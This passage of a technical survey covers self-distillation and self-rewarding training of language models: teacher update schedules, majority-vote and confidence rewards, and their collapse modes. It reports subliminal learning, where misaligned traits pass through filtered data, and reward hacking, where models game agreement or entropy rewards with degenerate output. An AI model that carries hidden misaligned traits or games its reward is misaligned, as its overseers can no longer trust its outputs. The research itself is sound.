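2. The teacher reads the problem, a reference solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and then the student's answer. It writes nothing. One pass through the text gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer.
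3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. The update changes only the student. The teacher keeps the weights of the starting model.

For an answer of N tokens, with p_T and p_S for the teacher's and student's probabilities, the loss is:

loss = (1/N) × sum over positions of [sum over tokens v of min(p_T(v) × log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)), τ)]

The limit τ caps each token's contribution to the inner sum. Without it, the sum would be the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that position.

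Suppose the problem is 17 × 6, the teacher has seen the solution, and the student has written "The product is". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that only three tokens can follow: the correct answer "102", the wrong answer "112", and "wait", which would begin a check.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution | With a cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.050 |
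| 112 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.181 | −0.181 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.069 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.535 | −0.200 |

Without the cap, the gradient for each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. A step therefore raises the score of "102" in proportion to 0.50 and lowers the scores of "112" and "wait" in proportion to 0.35 and 0.15. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the student's probabilities would become about 0.49 for "102", 0.35 for "112" and 0.17 for "wait".

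Zhao and colleagues added the cap because stylistic words, such as "so" and "maybe", otherwise dominate the loss. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence was 0.85 at these words and 0.14 at mathematical ones. The cap also kept accuracy from falling later in training.

A contribution that has reached the cap no longer changes with the student's weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient. With a cap of 0.05 in the example, the term for "102" drops out of the gradient, and the other two terms slightly raise "112" and "wait" at the expense of the correct answer. Read literally, the formula can therefore push the student away from the teacher where the two differ most.

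A trainer should therefore check how often the cap applies. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a cap of 0.05 in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. When the teacher's prompt included a full solution, the total divergence exceeded 0.05 at about a fifth of positions, averaged over ten models.

### Error messages and demonstrations

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no written solution. For a programming problem, the trainer runs the student's code and puts any error messages in the teacher's prompt, along with a successful answer from the same batch if there is one. The teacher then rescores the original answer. A token that led to the error should now get a lower probability, even though the test result doesn't show which tokens were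 at fault.

Shenfeld and colleagues' demonstration-based method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), aims to teach a model a new skill while preserving old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations moved the model to a KL divergence of 1.26 from its starting point. The demonstration-informed teacher was only 0.68 away, so the student has a nearer target. When one model learned three skills in sequence, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, which ordinary fine-tuning lost.

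The methods also differ in the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Forward KL, as in the formula above, weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability and tends to concentrate the student's probability on fewer options. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from reverse KL but got better results with forward KL. Li, Xue and colleagues found that neither was better in general. Reverse KL lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 30 points, but on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct it gained 3.0 points, compared with 1.3 for forward KL.

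### Accuracy and cost

In the best-known result for OPSD, Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME25, the 2025 questions of an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps. By step 100, the score had fallen to 41.1%. The 43.9% figure comes from choosing a checkpoint by its score on AIME25 itself.

The two larger models gained less than the smallest. By step 100, average accuracy over three competitions had risen from 37.1% to 42.5% for the 1.7B model, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4B model, and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the 8B model. Zhao and colleagues warn that training beyond 100 steps can cause collapse.

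OPSD generates far less text than GRPO. It needs one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while the GRPO runs in the same paper sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each, for a total of up to 128,000. Robert and Qader argue that this doesn't save computation, because an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2 seconds on Qwen3-8B. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) reports those timings from runs in which both methods generated eight answers of up to 4,096 tokens. The timings therefore reflect the extra pass through the teacher, but don't measure how long OPSD takes with its usual single short answer.

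With short answers, OPSD takes much less compute than GRPO. Li, Xue and colleagues ran 50 steps of each method on the same mathematics problems. OPSD took between 0.66 and 2.18 GPU-hours, depending on model size, and GRPO took between 114 and 280. OPSD raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, slightly more than GRPO did, but lowered the 8B model's from 64.1% to 60.8%.

### Whether the teacher uses the solution

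Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode, in which they first write out long reasoning. Zhao and colleagues turned thinking off for the student and on for the teacher. This was a second difference between the teacher and the student, and either difference could have produced the gains.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what the teacher saw. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three competitions with thinking mode off, at each method's best checkpoint.

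| Teacher's mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.3% |
| Thinking | The correct one | 33.1% |
| Thinking | One for a different problem | 33.2% |
| Thinking | None | 44.6% |
| Not thinking | The correct one | 19.5% |
| Not thinking | None | 20.4% |

The gain came from the thinking mode, and the correct solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. Many of the trained students had begun to think even in the mode meant to switch thinking off. When the researchers tested the students with thinking on, as Zhao and colleagues had, every version of the teacher gave about the same small gain, from 63.1% to around 65%.

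Li, Xue and colleagues found a similar result with answers instead of full solutions. Teachers given the correct answer raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 39.9%, and teachers given a consistently wrong answer raised it to 42.2%. The content of a solution may still matter a little when both copies use the same mode. Across five models trained on answers of up to 256 tokens, a full solution added 0.9 points on average, while an unrelated one subtracted 0.7.

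SDPO's reported advantage has a different weakness, which is that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They reported 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained on only one half. After 200 steps, GRPO had raised scores on the unseen half by 2.6 to 4.9 points in all three models, while SDPO had lowered them by 0.5 to 9.9 points. Both methods made large gains on the problems they trained on, so SDPO had learned those problems without becoming better at programming in general.

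Error messages may not help much either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on writing fast code for graphics processors. SDPO succeeded on 26.3% of tasks with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the feedback gave no clear benefit, but this is only weak evidence that it did harm.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems. For the Qwen3 models, the first updates from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed at least slightly away from that direction. These updates were nearly identical from run to run, whereas GRPO's varied widely. A consistent training signal therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's guidance is good. The measure has limits, though, because some of the same OPSD versions greatly improved accuracy with thinking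 off.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

Giving the teacher only the final answer changes its predictions little. Li, Hong and Lan measured how much adding information to the teacher's prompt changed the log-probability of each token the student had written. With worked solutions, the average change was 0.90 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. With only the answer to an AIME problem, it was 0.039, and most of that change came near the end, where the student states its result.

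This is because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it can carry at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of information. Over 500 tokens of reasoning, that averages about 0.014 nats per token.

They propose showing the teacher a correct answer that the student itself wrote to the same problem. If the correct and the failed answer begin in the same way, the teacher and student nearly agree until the two texts diverge, and the training signal is strongest there. This requires at least one success in the group. With a success rate p and groups of G answers, the share of answers that are wrong but have a correct one to learn from is:

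(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

For groups of eight, this is about 65% when the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 13% when it succeeds once in fifty. The method beat GRPO by more than five points on AIME for both models tested. But SDPO, which also shows its teacher successful answers from the same batch, failed to improve on new programming problems, so showing the teacher these answers doesn't guarantee general learning.

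Robert and Qader suggest that privileged information helps if the student could work it out when it later answers alone. In one comparison they review, the teacher saw a critique that kept the correct steps of the student's answer and rewrote only the wrong ones. This gave 5.27 points more than showing the teacher a reference solution, which changes its probabilities throughout the answer, including at steps the student already had right. However, a second model has to write the critique, which removes some of the appeal of teaching a model with itself.

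### How a confident teacher removes doubt

In the worked example, the update made "wait" less likely. A teacher that is given the solution doesn't need to stop and check, but the student does, because it assigns the wrong product a probability of 0.50. Over many answers, such updates can train a model to sound certain without making it more accurate.

Kim, Luo and colleagues studied this effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026). They first gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. They varied the help in its prompt and counted how often its output used ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

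| Help in the prompt | Score | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The shorter answers naturally contain fewer of these words, but the rate also fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

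The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. One version used answers written without help, and the other used answers written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the unaided answers and to 20.2% with the aided ones. On MATH500, an easier test, it fell from 92.2% to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively. Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from the reasoning in the answers.

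On-policy training did not prevent the problem. The same model's accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40% after SDPO with full solutions, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the drop smaller, but the model still did worse than before training.

Fewer expressions of doubt could be a symptom of worse reasoning instead of its cause. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This is evidence that expressing doubt helps reasoning, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length, since both decreased together. The ten words also don't cover every way of expressing uncertainty.

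A trainer cannot rely on answer length to detect the harm. When Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with thinking on for both copies, answers became 18% longer and average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%. Average accuracy can also rise while the answers become less varied. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

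### When self-distillation still helps

The best results come from narrow tasks whose test questions resemble the training questions. The chemistry data that Hübotter and colleagues used contain only six types of question. In Adhinarta and colleagues' rerun, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But SDPO lowered average accuracy on three other sciences and tool use by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6. That loss might be acceptable for a model that will only answer these six types of question.

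Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems used in training. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems and made answers up to eight times shorter, but it fell behind GRPO with 512. Accuracy on unseen competition problems suffered most when the training set was smallest, so the rapid early progress was misleading.

The effect of OPSD also depends on the starting model. In Li, Xue and colleagues' tests with training answers of up to 256 tokens, OPSD raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 3.4 points and lowered that of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning version, by 2.7. Short training answers generally worked better than long ones, probably because the teacher and student differ most near the beginning of an answer.

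OPSD can perform much worse when applied soon after another round of fine-tuning. Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked mathematics solutions, which brought its accuracy to 34.7%. OPSD then reduced that accuracy to 2.0%. The share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%, so a simple format check would have caught the collapse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

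A teacher can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of these lists without the owl instruction. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so more than 60% of the time. This is context distillation with an unintended result, because the student learned from the teacher's hidden prompt as well as from the visible task.

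The effect also occurred with harmful traits. A teacher misaligned by training on insecure code produced number lists, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with under 1% for the controls.

Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain mathematically why shared starting weights matter. Their proof considers a teacher that is one small training step away from the shared weights. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher, on any inputs, it also moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The proof covers only small steps, but in self-distillation the teacher and student share starting weights by design.

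Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it was fragile. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Most of the transfer came from a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens, and leaving those tokens out of the loss largely removed the effect. They also note that transfer is less surprising when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, as in OPSD, since these contain more information about the teacher than the text does.

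Filtering self-generated data by content is therefore useful but insufficient. A filter for correctness would have kept all 800 answers that damaged Kim and colleagues' model, and a filter for mentions of owls would have kept every list of numbers. If a checkpoint has an unwanted trait, it is safer to generate the data with an earlier checkpoint that lacks it, or with a different base model. The trainer should then test the student directly for that trait, on questions unlike the training data.

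## Choosing when to update the teacher

Self-distillation requires deciding whether to update the teacher's weights to follow the student's during training. An updated teacher can pass on skills the starting model lacked, but it also carries the student's mistakes into the training targets.

### Four schedules

The opening section introduced teachers that stay frozen, copy the student every M steps, or follow it as an EMA, φₜ = (1 − α)φₜ₋₁ + αθₜ, where θ is the student's weights and φ the teacher's. In a fourth schedule, conditional copying, the teacher takes the student's weights (φₜ = θₜ) only if the student passes set tests, and otherwise stays unchanged (φₜ = φₜ₋₁). Robert and Qader also mention an option in SDPO that mixes the student's weights with those of the starting model.

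The student's weights from k steps ago make up a share α(1 − α)ᵏ of an EMA teacher. With α = 0.04, about a third of the teacher comes from the last ten steps, about 13% (0.96⁵⁰) from before the last 50, and under 2% from before the last 100. A teacher copied from the student every 50 steps has almost the same average age, but 40 steps after a copy it contains nothing from the last 40 steps. A brief disturbance in the student therefore has a small, immediate effect on an EMA teacher, but it affects a copied teacher either fully or not at all, depending on when the copy happens.

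### A comparison on chemistry questions

Guo and colleagues compared twelve schedules for updating the teacher by training Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions. As in SDPO, the teacher usually saw a correct answer the student had written to the same question. In the test, the model answered 210 other questions 16 times each.

| Schedule | Accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|
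| Copy every step | No score: stopped at step 16 |
| Copy every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Copy every 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 or 20 steps | 0.596 to 0.673 |
| Copy every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| Frozen | 0.697 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 0.645 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 0.713 |

Copying the model being trained into the teacher at every step made responses grow past 8,000 tokens by step 10. Copying it every two steps delayed the breakdown until step 87, after which the average response jumped from about 2,600 tokens to 6,700 in a single step. Final accuracy was below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Intervals from 3 to 20 steps avoided the breakdown, but all did worse than never updating the teacher.

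The good result for 50 steps rests on very little copying. In a 100-step run, only the copy at step 50 could affect the student, because the next one came at the last step. The result therefore shows that one update helped, not that copying every 50 steps is safe. Longer runs of 300 steps gave a different picture:

| Schedule | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every 50 steps | 0.744 | 0.000 |
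| Frozen from the start | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Frozen after the copy at step 100 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 0.798 | 0.713 |
| Conditional copying | 0.809 | 0.806 |

When the student was copied into the teacher every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at step 187 and fell to zero by step 189, when the model had begun to repeat itself. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the copy at step 150, when the student's next-token entropy was about 0.98, roughly twice its average in the 100-step run. The run that kept the teacher from step 100 did not collapse, which supports the view that the later copies were the cause.

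Bad timing may not have been the whole cause. When the student was copied into the teacher every 50 steps, training collapsed in all three chemistry runs, between steps 189 and 230, and in all three biology runs, between steps 120 and 170. Because all six runs collapsed, the problem seems more regular than one unlucky copy. Training did not collapse on the same schedule in single runs on physics and tool use, though tool-use accuracy fell from 0.612 to 0.467.

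Guo and colleagues conclude that training stays stable because the teacher is completely frozen between updates, not because of the teacher's age. The 100-step results fit this conclusion, since the EMA teacher with the same average age did worse. The longer runs fit it less well, because the EMA teacher is never frozen, yet it did not collapse in any of the six chemistry and biology runs.

### Copying only when the student has improved

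The conditional rule, consolidation-gated teacher refresh (CGTR), copies the student into the teacher only if three conditions hold:

1. At least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. The average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its value at the last copy.
3. The longest response in the last five steps is less than 3.2 times the average length.

In the chemistry run, the rule made copies at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third copy was 0.844, so a fourth would have required more than 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher did not change for the last 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. Since the reward cannot exceed 1 and each copy raises the reward needed for the next one by at least 0.05, the rule allows only a limited number of copies and tends to make them early.

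Guo and colleagues removed each condition in turn:

| Conditions | Copies | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| No minimum wait | 12 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| No reward condition | 6 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| No length condition | 4 | 0.792 | 0.771 |

The reward condition matters most. Without it, the rule made copies while the reward was temporarily low, and the model collapsed at step 218. Without the minimum wait, the teacher followed the student too closely, and accuracy was lower but did not collapse. Without the length condition, the rule made one extra copy, at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the average. The evidence for this condition is the weakest because it is a difference of 0.035 between single runs.

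Guo and colleagues took the thresholds from the 100-step chemistry runs and did not adjust them for the other tasks. When they varied the thresholds on biology, none of the runs collapsed, and final accuracy stayed between 0.463 and 0.485. The biology test has only 50 questions, so that range is a difference of about one question.

CGTR's main advantage over EMA is that it avoids a late decline in accuracy. The two schedules' best accuracies were within 0.011 of each other on all four tasks, so a trainer who saves checkpoints and picks one with a separate validation set might lose little by using EMA.

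The reward condition also requires a reward that the student cannot distort. Here the reward came from an answer key. If the model graded its own answers, the reward could rise because the grading became more lenient, and the rule would copy into the teacher the errors it should keep out.

### Why other studies favor other schedules

| Study | Task | What the teacher also sees | EMA rate | EMA compared with a frozen teacher |
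|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Science, tool use, medicine, new facts | Expert demonstration | 0.01 to 0.05 | Better |
| Kim and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Correct solution | 0.05 | Worse |
| Guo and colleagues | Chemistry | Correct answer by the student | 0.04 | Higher peak, slightly lower finish |

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a fully live teacher, and training diverged. A frozen teacher was stable but consistently weaker than EMA. Kim and colleagues found the opposite ranking on mathematics, where both teachers lowered accuracy but the frozen one lowered it less.

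Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found problems with both in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained with SDPO on mathematics. Average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests was 67.4% before training, 71.9% with a frozen teacher and 65.3% with EMA at 0.05. They then moved the teacher 40% of the way to the student every ten steps and froze it in between. This matches ten EMA steps, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40, but average accuracy was 71.8%. Fully copying the student to the teacher every ten steps did slightly better, at 72.9%. This is good evidence that moving the teacher continuously can itself do harm. However, the mathematics checkpoints they analyze run only to step 50, too early to show the kind of collapse that Guo and colleagues saw.

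When Wang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, training with the EMA teacher at 0.05 collapsed after the third task. With the frozen teacher, the model still forgot what it had learned. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first task but fell to 34.4% by the end, and its tool-use accuracy ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category. When a model is trained on a sequence of different tasks, the choice of training method may therefore matter more than the teacher's update schedule.

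A fourth result favors a very slow EMA. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains assistants to use the personal details a task requires without revealing others. The model writes reasons for sharing or withholding each detail, and the teacher sees them. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and an EMA rate of 0.001, 55.3% of responses included every required detail and no forbidden one, compared with 47.1% without the EMA updates. The test has 73 cases, so the difference is about six cases.

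Updating the teacher compounds the effect of the extra information, which probably explains part of the disagreement. As the previous section explained, a teacher that sees the solution expresses less doubt. Suppose the solution makes any copy of the model express doubt 20% less often. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher keeps 80% of its original expressions of doubt and stays there. If the trainer then copies the student into the teacher, the next target is 80% of 80%, or 64%, and after another copy it is 51%. An EMA teacher moves in the same direction gradually. Kim and colleagues attribute their result to this kind of feedback, and found that a learning rate ten times lower only delayed the damage. Compounding is useful if the extra information mainly adds a useful skill.

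Which teacher works better depends on the task, even when the method stays the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, EMA at 0.05 did better than the frozen teacher after science training, with 72.3% against 69.5% on science questions. It did worse after mathematics training, with 34.4% against 56.4% on AIME. These results agree with Shenfeld and colleagues on science and with Kim and colleagues on mathematics. The tool-use result fits this pattern less well, since the frozen teacher was slightly better there, at 55.5% against 52.8%.

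The models also differ. Kim and colleagues' comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length and often expresses doubt. A confident teacher could therefore harm it more than it could harm Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Shenfeld and colleagues used.

The choice of checkpoint can also reverse the ranking. In Guo and colleagues' 300-step runs, EMA scored higher than the teacher frozen from the start when each was measured at its best checkpoint (0.798 to 0.738), but lower at the end of the run (0.713 to 0.725). Shenfeld and colleagues and *It Takes Two* both chose checkpoints by validation score, which favors EMA because it hides a late decline.

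Finally, the effect of an EMA rate depends on the batch size and the length of the run. At a rate of 0.001, the weights averaged into the teacher in *It Takes Two* were eventually about 1,000 steps old on average. With two examples per step and 590 in the training set, that is more than three passes through the data. The weights in Guo and colleagues' EMA teacher were 24 steps old on average, or about a fifth of a pass. Over the full 8,850 steps, however, even the slower teacher moved almost completely away from its starting weights, so it was not equivalent to a frozen teacher.

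These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference affects the results. However, they all indicate that a teacher that follows the student almost immediately is dangerous.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start with a frozen teacher.** Track accuracy on held-out problems, including some unlike the training data. If accuracy falls, change what the teacher sees or use another method, because a moving teacher may compound the same error.
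2. **Try one copy.** If accuracy rises and then levels off, copy the student into the teacher and continue. Also continue the frozen run for comparison, since the frozen teacher may still have something to teach.
3. **Add further copies conditionally.** Require a minimum wait, a real improvement and normal response lengths. Guo and colleagues set the reward threshold at about 2.5 times the noise in the five-step average, which covered 320 responses. With a quarter as many responses, the noise would double and the threshold should rise to about 0.1.
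4. **If EMA is more practical, start slowly.** Wang and colleagues got their best overall mathematics results among the EMA rates at 0.01 and their worst at 0.05. Calculate the teacher's average age, (1 − α)/α steps, and compare it with the length of a pass through the data.
5. **Save both models before every copy.** Guo and colleagues call a bad copy irreversible, but a trainer who has kept the earlier student and teacher can go back to them.
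6. **Test the schedule for as long as the real run will last.** A 100-step test would have recommended copying every 50 steps.

### Signs that the schedule is wrong

**Response lengths.** With copying every two steps, the longest responses began to grow relative to the average about 12 steps before the breakdown. This ratio can raise false alarms, because one to three very long responses out of 64 pushed it over 3.2 early in training. It can also miss a complete breakdown, because responses were limited to 8,192 tokens. Once the average reached 6,700, the ratio could be no more than about 1.2, and CGTR's length condition would have allowed a copy. A trainer should therefore also track the average length and the share of responses that reach the limit. On mathematics, the danger may instead be that responses become too short, since Kim and colleagues' EMA teacher made them shorter as accuracy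 fell.

**Entropy.** In the long chemistry run with EMA, entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 while accuracy fell from its peak. Wang and colleagues also saw late increases at EMA rates of 0.02 and 0.05. But when copying every 50 steps led to collapse, entropy fell sharply, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Low entropy isn't always a problem, since the run with a frozen teacher ended at 0.16 with an accuracy of 0.725. High entropy doesn't guarantee variety either. The self-distilled model from the previous section had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts, so Robert and Qader recommend also measuring success over several attempts.

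**The gap between teacher and student.** In Wang and colleagues' runs with fast EMA, the divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions grew late in training, as did entropy. With a frozen teacher, the divergence slowly shrank. They interpret this as the teacher becoming outdated, but the student may instead have learned what it could from the teacher. Held-out accuracy can help distinguish these explanations. The average gap is a poor guide by itself. In Guo and colleagues' sweep, it was 0.004 when the student was copied into the teacher every 8 steps and 0.005 when it was copied every 50, although accuracy differed by 0.16. Guo and colleagues instead look for a short rise in the gap after each copy that fades as the student adapts. If the gap doesn't rise and entropy then grows, they take this as a sign that the teacher has absorbed the student's errors.

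## Using the model's majority answer or confidence as the label

Majority voting uses the model's most common answer to a question as the label, so a trainer can use questions that nobody has answered. It doesn't need the extra information that a self-distillation teacher is usually given and the student isn't, such as a reference solution.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). Each step works as follows:

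1. The model answers each question in the batch 32 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. Responses without a readable answer don't vote.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the matching responses more likely, and the updated model supplies the next votes.

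In the same year, Zuo and colleagues published TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which uses nearly the same procedure but trains on the unlabeled test questions. Voting adds little computation to either method, because reinforcement learning already samples a group of responses to each question.

### How one vote affects the next

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 50% of the time, the right answer 30%, and various other answers 20%. A simplified update multiplies the majority answer's share by e (about 2.72), then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. This exactly maximizes the vote reward minus the KL divergence from the previous model, with equal weight on both.

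| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (the majority) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If the majority answer is right, the same arithmetic raises the right answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88 and lowers the wrong answer's from 0.30 to 0.07. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.88 whether the majority answer is right or wrong, so a rising reward is no evidence that the labels are correct.

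Measuring the KL divergence from the starting model instead would stop the majority's share at 0.73, but only if the penalty is strong. SRT uses a coefficient of 0.001, which lets the majority's odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ rather than e.

Suppose the majority answer is right on 70 questions out of 100, with the same shares as above. The accuracy of a single answer starts at 44%, reaches 64% after two updates and approaches 70%. The majority answer is still right on only 70 questions, and the model now almost never gives the right answer to the other 30. If training on one question didn't affect the others, training on the majority answer could therefore raise single-answer accuracy only to the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote.

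Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that TTRL exceeded this limit. The majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% after. After training, even single answers were right more often, on average, than the original majority answer. The calculation above treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can improve the answers to others.

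### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each training set. It did about as well as training on reference answers with two of the sets, MATH (12,000 problems) and older AIME problems (919).

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of the final accuracy of a run that used reference answers, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

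After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. The arithmetic above doesn't predict this, because in it each question keeps its own majority answer. But the reward depends only on whether the answers to a question agree, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum. On hard problems, this may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

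A small training set can prevent this kind of collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its sampled answers to each problem soon became nearly unanimous, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training stopped changing the model once the votes were unanimous, since equal rewards give no learning signal. With a large set, training keeps reaching questions on which the samples disagree.

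Whether training on the majority answer stays stable also depends on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the majority vote over 16 responses and used eight of them for the update. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, stayed stable. The main text reports that it improved on both mathematics and science, but the appendix describes it as stable only on mathematics.

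Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it answered 0 to a question about a sucrose solution and another about a moment of inertia, even though its written reasoning contained the correct results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

Wrong labels alone probably don't explain these failures. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the reference answers with the starting model's most common wrong answers and kept these labels fixed. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, although the Llama models got worse at 50%. These labels differ from question to question and can't all become 0 as the model changes.

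### Collapse with an external reward

Performance can rise and then collapse even when the reward is external, so this pattern alone does not show that self-generated labels are at fault. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, using a grader that ran each program and returned 1 or 0 as the reward. The share of the model's programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

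The 200-step run used one random seed, but Lin found the same pattern in shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes. Lin attributes the collapse to continued optimization that narrows the model's behavior. A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. In three 50-step runs, each starting where the previous one ended, the penalized model finished at 7%, 10% and 8%. According to Lin, the penalty held the model near a checkpoint that had already deteriorated.

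The reward curves can distinguish this failure from a voting collapse. Lin's reward was the pass rate, so it fell when the pass rate fell. In SRT, the reward jumped toward its maximum as accuracy on other problems fell. In the DAPO experiment's control, training on reference answers for the same problems kept improving the model. The jump in reward and the control result are together good evidence that voting caused the collapse on DAPO.

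### Rewarding confidence

A trainer can also reward the model's confidence without counting answers. One such reward is self-certainty, the basis of a method called Intuitor. For a response of N tokens, it is:

reward = (1/N) × sum over positions of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The reward has no upper limit. A related method rewards low entropy, and its reward reaches a maximum of zero when the model is certain of every token.

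Neither reward depends on whether the final answer is right, or even on whether repeated answers agree. A model can increase both by writing text that is easy to predict. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained to reduce entropy repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

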